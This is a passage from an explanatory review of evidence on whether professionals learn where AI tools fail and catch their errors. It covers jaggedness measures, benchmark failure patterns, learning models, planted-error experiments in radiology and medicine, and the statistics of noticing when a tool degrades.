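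The term comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 758 consultants realistic tasks that senior people at the firm had helped design. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

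The researchers had chosen another task, a business case, because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

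The consultants were doing familiar work in their own field, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that they relied on GPT-4 too much because they couldn't see where its abilities ended. This evidence comes from a single task that the researchers chose so that GPT-4 would fail, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The experiment shows that expertise in the work doesn't by itself reveal a tool's limits, but it can't show whether long use would, because the consultants didn't have months to get to know the tool.

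*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a model's jaggedness relative to human performance. For each task, the measure subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of human scores. The model's jaggedness is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model that beat people by the same margin on every task would score zero and count as smooth, because a user could predict its weak spots from human ones.

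As a worked example, Morris and colleagues calculate jaggedness from one mathematics test and one visual reasoning test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, which gives 0.91. Two tests can't establish a trend, but if jaggedness fell like this across many tasks, professionals could rely more on their own sense of how difficult a task is.

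### Elementary failures in November 2026

The leading models still fail some tasks that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four that test the same skill, with small changes to names, order or layout. The paper measured how often a model got a single try right, and how often it would get all 16 tries right, four on each question in a family.

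| Model | Single tries correct | Families with all 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also counted refusals as failures, which made Claude Opus 5.5's result in the last column more than four points worse. A user who wants to learn from experience can learn more from the pattern of the failures than from their number.

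A model's failure on one question is a surprisingly poor guide to whether it will fail similar ones. When the 12 best models were tested on families of four similar questions, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it had trouble with just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that lacked the skill a family calls for should fail most of its questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but had few problems with its three near-copies. A user who tried those three first would have had good reason to trust the answer to the fourth.

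How hard people found a question was also a misleading guide to how well models would do on it. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do best where people did worst (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logic and arithmetic, where models were nearly perfect, and best on questions about pictures, where models were weakest. Because the human and model figures come from partly different sets of questions, only the order of the categories is comparable. That order is still roughly the reverse of what a user would expect if she judged the model as she would a person.

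The errors did follow some broad patterns. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. An attentive user could learn within weeks that a model's account of a crowded picture needs checking, but she would have much more trouble learning which crowded pictures it gets wrong.

### How people generalise from what they have seen

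Users can't try every question, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, made the first large measurement of how people do this. Participants recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates, covering 79 kinds of task from elementary arithmetic to law.

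For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. For example, they saw no connection between a question about a television comedy and one about sums. When they did see a connection, wrong answers counted for more than right ones. In a statistical model of the responses, the chance of a changed estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also tended to doubt the AI's chemistry if it got a simple question about colours wrong, though a right answer to that question told them nothing about its chemistry.

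That is a sensible way to reason about a person, but it can fail in both directions with a tool whose abilities are uneven. Meta's Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of players who swapped positions in one football puzzle but lost track of them in an almost identical one. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would also get the other question right, which it didn't.

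Vafa and colleagues then asked which models best fit people's expectations. A model scores higher when people are confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 fitted best of eight models, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who needs to be 99% confident because mistakes have serious consequences, GPT-4 fitted worst, scoring 0.379, while the small and much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. That gap is narrow, and the calculation uses simulated beliefs about models that are now old. Still, it shows how a better model can be harder to use safely, because its successes raise people's expectations even on tasks where it still fails.

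The respondents were not professionals judging a tool in their own field, and they saw only one answer rather than a year's worth. A laboratory experiment suggests that part of the difficulty is specific to AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than those of generative AI. Their predictions leaned towards their own preferences to a broadly similar degree in both cases, and this habit works better for predicting people.

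Repeated use with good feedback does help people learn where a tool fails, within limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, tested this with online workers, who decided over many rounds whether to accept an AI's verdict on whether an object was defective. After each round, the workers learned whether the verdict had been right, which gave them the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for. The experiments varied the AI's error boundary, the line that divides the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Some boundaries were simple, with errors on objects of a particular shape and colour, for instance, while others involved more features. Depending on the boundary, the AI got objects beyond the line wrong either always or only some of the time.

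Workers did better when the boundary between what the AI got right and wrong was simple and its errors were consistent. An AI scan reader that fails on most postoperative scans meets both conditions. General language models tend to fail less predictably. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, so even a user who remembered the exact question couldn't have known whether the model would answer it correctly the next time.

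### How fast can a user learn the map?

The economist Joshua Gans models this learning problem mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He compares the tasks a tool might face to a river, and the tasks it can answer correctly to pylons in the water. Between pylons the tool has to interpolate, which he compares to laying planks from one pylon to the next. Its answers tend to be less accurate where the pylons are farther apart, just as longer planks sag more.

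Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If X is the length of a span, the engineer's average is E[X] and the walker's is E[X²]/E[X], which is larger whenever the spans differ. Gans's full model places the pylons at random with density λ. Gaps then average 1/λ, but the gaps a user encounters average 2/λ. The expected squared error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, so the user's average error is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that a test sampling every gap equally would measure.

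Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the long spans. In the model, this is why a tool's test scores can rise steadily while its users keep being surprised.

The result assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly over the range of possible questions. If developers train the tool mostly on the questions users ask most often, a typical user's questions will fall in the wide gaps between training questions less often than the formula predicts. A specialist with unusual cases would encounter those gaps more often than it predicts.

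A user who could see the pylons would cross the short spans and stay off the long ones, and even a poor bridge would then be useful to her. Normally she can't see them, so she has to learn the reliability map by testing. Gans assumes that each test reveals the tool's error on one task, with some noise, and that she expects similar tasks to have similar errors. He also assumes that she always tests the kind of task she is least sure about. After t tests, her remaining uncertainty about the worst-known part of the map is at most about

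4 × s² × γ(t) / t,

where s² measures the noise in the feedback and γ(t) is the most information that any t tests could give her about the map. The more complicated the map, the faster γ(t) grows and the more slowly the limit falls.

How slowly this happens depends on how many differences between cases affect how well the tool works, such as the scanner, the patient's history or the wording of a request. Gans gives growth rates for γ(t) that allow a rough calculation. If the map is rough and cases differ in one way, halving the limit takes about four times as many tests. If they differ in five ways, it takes about 64 times as many. A professional who reached a given limit after 100 tests would need 400 to halve it in the first case and 6,400 in the second. At 20 uses a day, 6,400 tests would take almost a year and a half, and the provider might well have replaced the model by then.

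Gans calls this a "speed limit on mastery", but that overstates what he proves. His theorem limits how much uncertainty can remain for a user who tests this way, but it doesn't rule out faster learning. A clever user might guess the right pattern early, or a colleague might tell her. The theorem also makes the generous assumption that the user seeks out the tasks she understands least, even dangerous ones, checks every answer, and works with a model that never changes. A radiologist on a night shift does none of this. Gans concludes that, in practice, people can quickly learn what works in a narrow, stable routine but struggle with open-ended tasks.

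### Experts can also trust a tool too little

The same model predicts the opposite mistake. A cautious user stops giving the tool the tasks it once failed, so she gets no more feedback on them. If a new version can do those tasks well, she won't find out unless she tries them again. Gans calls this the abstention trap, and in his model it can last forever.

Experts sometimes underrate AI badly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problem-solving. The typical expert expected this to happen after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the virologists.

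The result shows that experts can know a field deeply and still have an outdated view of what AI can do in it. An overseer with that view would override correct outputs. The result isn't a clear example of Gans's trap, though, because these experts were forecasting and many may have had little experience with the latest models.

### What years of daily flying taught airline pilots

Few studies have followed professionals who used one AI tool for years, partly because few tools have stayed the same for that long. Aviation has a longer record. In the 1980s, airlines introduced flight management systems, computers that plan a route and steer the aircraft along it by switching between autopilot modes. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, examined how well airline pilots understood these systems.

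In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (1992), Sarter and Woods collected pilots' reports of times the automation had surprised them, and watched crews who were learning to fly with it. Training and ordinary flying had made pilots proficient in standard operations, but they still had gaps in their understanding of how the automation worked, and in some situations they had trouble keeping track of what it was doing. Two years later, in a follow-up of the same title, Sarter and Woods put 20 experienced pilots through a simulated flight with events that probed their understanding. The pilots could operate the system in normal conditions, but the gaps showed up when something unusual happened and they had little time.

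By Kahneman and Klein's standards, these pilots had good conditions for learning. The system followed fixed rules, they had a manual and instructors, and they could usually see the aircraft's response within seconds. But their routine limited what they learned. Thousands of ordinary flights used only the same few modes, and each smooth flight gave them another reason to think they knew the system.

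A professional who uses a language model has a harder version of this problem. Her routine work also involves only part of what the tool can do, but no manual lists the tool's modes, and the same request can produce different results. The comparison with pilots isn't exact, because a pilot has to predict what the automation will do next, while a radiologist usually has a finished output and some time to examine it.

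### Where experience and expertise do help

The best evidence in favour of experts comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 15 language models and a group of specialists could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Both did poorly, with the models right on 14% to 26% of the tasks and the specialists on about 20%.

The specialists, however, knew which of their own predictions to trust. They rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' own ratings had almost no connection with their accuracy, but Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were also more accurate on tasks the specialists rated more feasible.

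This seems to conflict with Kelly and colleagues' finding that tasks that are harder for people are easier for machines, but the two tests probably involve different kinds of difficulty. Some experiments are hard for both people and machines to predict because established principles don't settle the result, and a specialist can recognise these from her knowledge of the field. Counting overlapping keys in a photograph is hard for a model because of how it processes images, and a specialist wouldn't learn that from her training.

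Domain experts can therefore recognize some of the questions on which a tool is likely to be unreliable, namely those where the problem itself is uncertain. If a tool confidently answers a question that the evidence can't settle, an expert has good reason to doubt it even if she has never used the tool. *SciPredict* doesn't show that experts can predict failures peculiar to a particular tool, because the specialists rated the tasks and not the models.

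Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, which is another reason for some optimism. An expert who notices that a case is strange can slow down and check everything, whatever the tool's record on such cases. That protects her from the tool's failures on strange cases, but not from its failures on cases that look routine.

Long use can teach an expert where a tool fails if the tool's errors follow a simple pattern and the expert soon learns whether it was right. A radiologist at a neurosurgical centre may read many postoperative scans a day with the same software and learn from the surgeons, often within hours, whether there was a bleed. If the software tends to flag calcium as blood, she has a fair chance of noticing. But if she asks a general language model a different question each week and rarely finds out whether the answer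 was right, ten years of use may teach her little about when to doubt its answers.

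## Do experts catch a tool's errors, and does seniority help?

An expert who hasn't learned where a tool fails may still catch individual errors. A radiologist who knows what fresh blood looks like can reject a false alarm without knowing why the software raised it. If experts could do this reliably, gaps in their knowledge of the tool would matter less, and the most senior people would be the safest overseers. Researchers have tested whether experts catch errors by deliberately making tools give wrong answers.

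### How a planted-error experiment works

In a planted-error experiment, researchers give professionals advice on cases whose correct answers the researchers know. They make the advice wrong on some cases, without saying which, and measure how often the professionals accept the wrong advice.

Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too rare to study. If a tool misreads 1% of cases, a reader would have to go through about 1,200 cases to see 12 errors, but an experiment can put 12 errors into 40 cases. A hospital also couldn't ethically give its doctors wrong suggestions about real patients.

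The setting in these experiments is artificial. Often the researchers write the suggestions themselves instead of using a real tool, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The errors may not resemble those of a real product. Participants may be less careful than they would be at work because no patient is at risk, or more careful because they have no queue of waiting cases.

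The high error rate could distort the results in either direction. People who keep running into errors may become suspicious, while people whose tool is nearly always right may stop checking. A planted-error experiment can therefore show that wrong advice changes decisions, and whether it affects some people more than others, but not what share of a tool's errors the same people would miss at work.

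The size of the effect also depends on what researchers compare. Let A₀ be a professional's accuracy without advice, A₊ her accuracy with right advice and A₋ her accuracy with wrong advice, all on equally hard cases. Then

A₊ − A₋ = (A₊ − A₀) + (A₀ − A₋).

The first bracket is how much right advice helps her, and the second is how much wrong advice harms her. Some experiments measure only their total, which can be large even if the harm is modest.

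### Twenty-seven radiologists and 12 wrong suggestions

According to the review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it isn't a diagnosis.

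The radiologists saw each mammogram with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Ten correct suggestions were weak evidence of that, since a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
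|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Seniority helped readers catch the tool's errors. When the tool suggested the wrong category in 12 cases, the average inexperienced reader still chose the right one in two or three, and the average very experienced reader in five or six. Inexperienced readers were also the most biased towards suggestions that were too high, scoring 4.0 on a measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

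The table also shows that even the very experienced readers gave the wrong category on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. These readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, had expected wrong advice to affect less experienced readers in particular, and said he was surprised that it affected highly experienced ones too.

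This group had only five people. Judging from the spread of their scores, the true average for radiologists like them could be anywhere from about 34% to 57%. Even 34% is above the averages of the other two groups, so the benefit of seniority is probably real. But even at 57%, they would still get more than four in ten of these cases wrong.

The falls of 37 to 60 percentage points are harder to interpret, because they measure the difference between accuracy with right suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones (A₊ − A₋). Right suggestions may have raised the radiologists' accuracy above its usual level, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so the experiment gives no estimate of the effect in routine screening.

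### When seniority protects almost completely

Two other imaging experiments found much stronger protection. The first, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 residents (doctors training as radiologists). Each resident assessed 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with a percentage described as the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Differences in difficulty between cases therefore couldn't explain the result.

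Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of those with a misleading one. On cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year were right in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, so misleading estimates hardly affected them, even though they had far less experience than Dratsch's senior radiologists.

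The task probably explains much of the difference. The residents read written descriptions of the images, so someone else had already found the abnormality and described it. The misleading estimates were also far off, by a median of 41 percentage points. After each case, the residents had to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate, which encouraged them to question it. The senior residents clearly noticed when an estimate was misleading, since their median confidence was 5 out of 5 for sound estimates and 1 out of 5 for misleading ones.

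The other experiment used real scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, in the brain scans of 20 patients. They read every scan both with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers gave 18 all-clears without AI and 14 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 with and without it.

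Some of these false alarms marked harmless features, such as an artery that widens where a branch leaves it. An experienced reader can look at the marked spot, recognise the feature and dismiss the alarm. A BI-RADS category, by contrast, sums up a judgment about the whole image, so a reader often can't refute it with a single fact. This difference may explain why seniority protected readers fully in one experiment and only partly in the other, but the groups were so small that chance could also account for some of the gap.

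### Radiographers and a tool that really was weak

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real tool, whereas most planted-error experiments invent one. The software looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. It had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study. It gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence.

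The participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each assessed up to three examinations online. They first gave their own opinion, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the software, and finally its yes-or-no answer. When that answer was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%.

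These falls measure harm directly, because every participant had first answered without the tool. But they come from only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. The evidence that students were easier to sway is firmer. They said the software's answer had changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for radiographers.

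Even before they saw the tool's output, the participants answered a question with two possible answers correctly only about half the time. Many viewed the X-rays on a phone, which is a poor way to read them. Professionals with proper screens might have had more confidence in their own readings and been harder to mislead.

### Clinicians diagnosing autism

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 clinicians who had finished medical training and 10 who had not. Each clinician read the records of four children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software suggested a diagnosis and underlined the sentences that matched official diagnostic criteria.

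When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees were right in none of four decisions (0%) and the trained clinicians in four of six (66.7%). One correct decision by a trainee would have raised the trainees' rate to 25%, so the result suggests a difference but doesn't reliably measure its size.

The trained clinicians seem to have caught more of the software's errors because they were less inclined to follow it, not because they were better at the task. Without it, they were right 68% of the time and the trainees 65%. When its suggestion was right, they did slightly worse than the trainees.

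In one record, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion made the right decision, but only three of the six who read the same record without the software did, so careless reading explains more of this failure than automation bias does.

### Models with a hidden bias, and explanations that didn't help

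The largest of these experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect people from bad advice. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

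The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that each prediction relied on.

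| Condition | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmap should have exposed the biased model's error, because it highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density common in old age. Clinicians who saw it did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the margin of error ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit remains possible. Sarah Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what the heatmap shows before it can help them.

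Heatmaps did no better in the radiography experiment. On examinations showing an abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the software's yes-or-no answer. The autism software displayed its evidence sentence by sentence, but the trainees still followed its wrong suggestions.

A bias like the one about age produces simple, consistent errors that people can learn to predict. But these clinicians saw only three biased predictions and had no long record of right and wrong answers to learn from. Such errors can also be hard to spot in a single case, because an 80-year-old with pneumonia is not unusual.

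### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis, reasons for and against it, and a list of tests to order. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically.

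Physicians in both groups could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Expert graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points overall and 18.3 points on the first-choice diagnosis alone.

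The effect on the physicians who were misled was probably larger than the overall drop in scores. Only three of the six cases had flawed recommendations, so if these scores average all six and the other three were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

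The trial shows that physicians can be misled by an AI tool's errors even after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The main finding still mostly applies even though current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how physicians responded to them.

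Doctors did even worse when reviewing finished text. Biro and colleagues reported a simulation in 2025 in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-written replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

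Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth replied to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

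This simulation shows that practising doctors will approve text with serious errors even when editing it is their only task. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. Because every doctor worked from drafts, the simulation can't show how many would have missed the same danger signs when writing a reply themselves.

### Why fluent text is harder to check than a label

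A radiologist can check a label by looking at the image and deciding on a label herself. If the two differ, she knows at once that there is something to resolve. A page of text makes many claims, and she can agree with the first ten while the eleventh is false. Suppose a draft contains 30 statements and each is 99% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the draft contains at least one is

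1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

At 30 seconds a statement, a full check takes 15 minutes, which may be longer than the professional would have needed to write the draft, so she will usually check only part of the draft. To choose that part well, she would need a map of where the tool is reliable, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers don't have one. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted filing must decide whether to focus on the accuracy of quotations, the strength of the cited authorities or the soundness of the analysis, without evidence of which the tool tends to get wrong.

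Some errors in text also can't be found by reading the text alone. The public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries of the law were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had used the AI tools of the two big legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. If a lawyer asks such a tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the answer might be that the courts are split, with a case cited in support. The case exists, so looking up the citation won't expose the error. The lawyer has to read the case to find that it doesn't support the answer.

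Lawyers sometimes fail at the easier check too. Scientific American reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors, though some involve people without a lawyer. The database can't show how often lawyers catch such errors, because errors they correct before filing never reach a court.

Fluent writing may itself mislead experts. Clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes in a colleague's draft give a reader reason to check the facts, but a language model's drafts seldom contain them. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly. A test would have to give some experts wrong advice in a confident paragraph and give others the same advice as a bare label.

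Sánchez also suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. When software draws a box around a possible growth, a colonoscopist can look inside the box in a second, but a physician given a well-argued diagnosis has to work through the case herself to check it, so the tool saves her little time.

### Why omissions are harder to catch than false statements

An omission, unlike a false statement, gives the reader nothing to check, as when the dosing aid fails to warn about a dangerous combination of drugs. To notice that a draft reply leaves out a possible blood clot, a doctor has to work out from the patient's message what the reply should have contained, which means doing most of the task herself.

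Readers may also be reassured when a tool flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. So some of the readers were spending less time on the evidence, rather than weighing it and reaching the wrong verdict.

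The study was small and was designed to include unusually many AI errors. But it compared the same readers on the same cancers with and without the tool, so the 32-point fall reflects harm from the missing prompts rather than the difficulty of the cases. The readers were working screeners, but their training did not protect them from missing prompts the way it protected the very experienced aneurysm readers from false alarms.

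The simulation with patient messages gives weaker support. Fifteen of the 20 doctors failed to notice that a draft had missed ketoacidosis, but at least 13 also missed each of the other errors, including the misspelled medicine. With only one draft for each error, this difference is too small to show that omissions were harder to catch. The doctors seem to have missed both kinds of error because they read quickly.

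### Where the experiments conflict

| Study and professionals | Sample | Effect of wrong advice | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | 27 | 37 to 60 points below accuracy with right advice | Very experienced readers resisted best but still erred on over half |
| Aneurysm study, scan readers | 9 | All-clear ratings on false alarms fell from 19 to 7 of 30 among the inexperienced | No fall among the very experienced |
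| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, radiology residents | 20 | 32 points below accuracy with right advice among juniors | Almost no fall among seniors |
| Rainey and colleagues, radiographers and students | 94 | 4.3 to 9.6 points below unaided accuracy | Smaller fall among the qualified, but no significant difference in accuracy |
| Leroy and colleagues, clinicians | 21 | Trainees wrong on all four decisions | Trained clinicians right on four of six |
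| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians | 457 | 11.3 points below unaided accuracy | Compared explanations, not seniority |
| Qazi and colleagues, physicians | 44 | 14.0 points below the group with sound advice | Compared advice, not seniority |
| Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors | 20 | Missed two-thirds of faulty drafts | All were practising doctors |

The effects of wrong advice range from about 4 to 60 points, partly because the studies measured different things. Adding the gain from right advice to the loss from wrong advice makes some of the results more comparable. In the radiography study, right answers from the software raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points and radiographers' by 14.7, so the totals are 22.6 for students and 19.0 for radiographers. For the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study who saw no heatmaps, the total is 14.2. These totals are still well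 below the 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment, so the difference in measures explains only part of the gap.

The order of events probably explains some of the remaining difference. The radiographers and students gave an answer before they saw the tool's, and most kept it. The mammography readers gave a single assessment, with the tool's suggestion already visible. They also had to choose among several categories, some of which differ only by degree, and a suggestion can easily sway such a close decision.

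In the radiography study's totals, the software moved the qualified radiographers' accuracy almost as much as the students'. The radiographers lost less when it was wrong and gained slightly more when it was right, as good overseers should. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, by contrast, did only slightly better than their juniors when the suggestion was right, but much better when it was wrong.

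"Experienced" can mean a radiologist with 15 years of practice, a resident in her fourth year or a radiographer who qualified a few months ago. Even so, wrong advice misled the more experienced group less in all five experiments that compared levels of experience. Each experiment was small, but their agreement makes it likely that seniority helps.

The evidence that expertise isn't enough comes from simulations in which five very experienced mammography readers, ten working screeners and 20 primary care doctors all missed many errors. These results don't reliably show how often experts miss errors in ordinary work, but they do show that we can't assume a qualified person will notice a wrong output just because she has the knowledge to recognise it.

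Doctors had trouble rejecting a confident colleague's mistakes even before AI tools arrived. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. But a tool can give advice on every case a department sees, while a colleague gives it on only a few difficult cases a week.

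## Do experts notice when a tool changes or gets worse?

The planted-error experiments tested whether professionals reject a wrong output when they see one. Noticing that a tool has got worse is a different task, because no single output shows it. If a radiologist catches her software missing a bleed, she can't tell from that alone whether it has got worse, since it would sometimes miss bleeds even if its error rate hadn't changed. To find out whether misses have become more common, she has to compare many recent cases with many earlier ones.

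Suppose she uses a tool 100 times a week and its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Before the change she met about five errors a week, but in most weeks chance alone put the number anywhere from two to nine. After the change, nearly half of her weeks would still bring nine errors or fewer. If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of cases that gives her an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is roughly

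n ≈ [(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

She needs about 150 cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, and about 800, or eight weeks of work, to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. If the change affects only postoperative scans, and these make up a tenth of her cases, she has to wait ten times as long. These figures assume that she knows the old rate, recognises every error and keeps count.

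### A tool that failed in front of 48 participants

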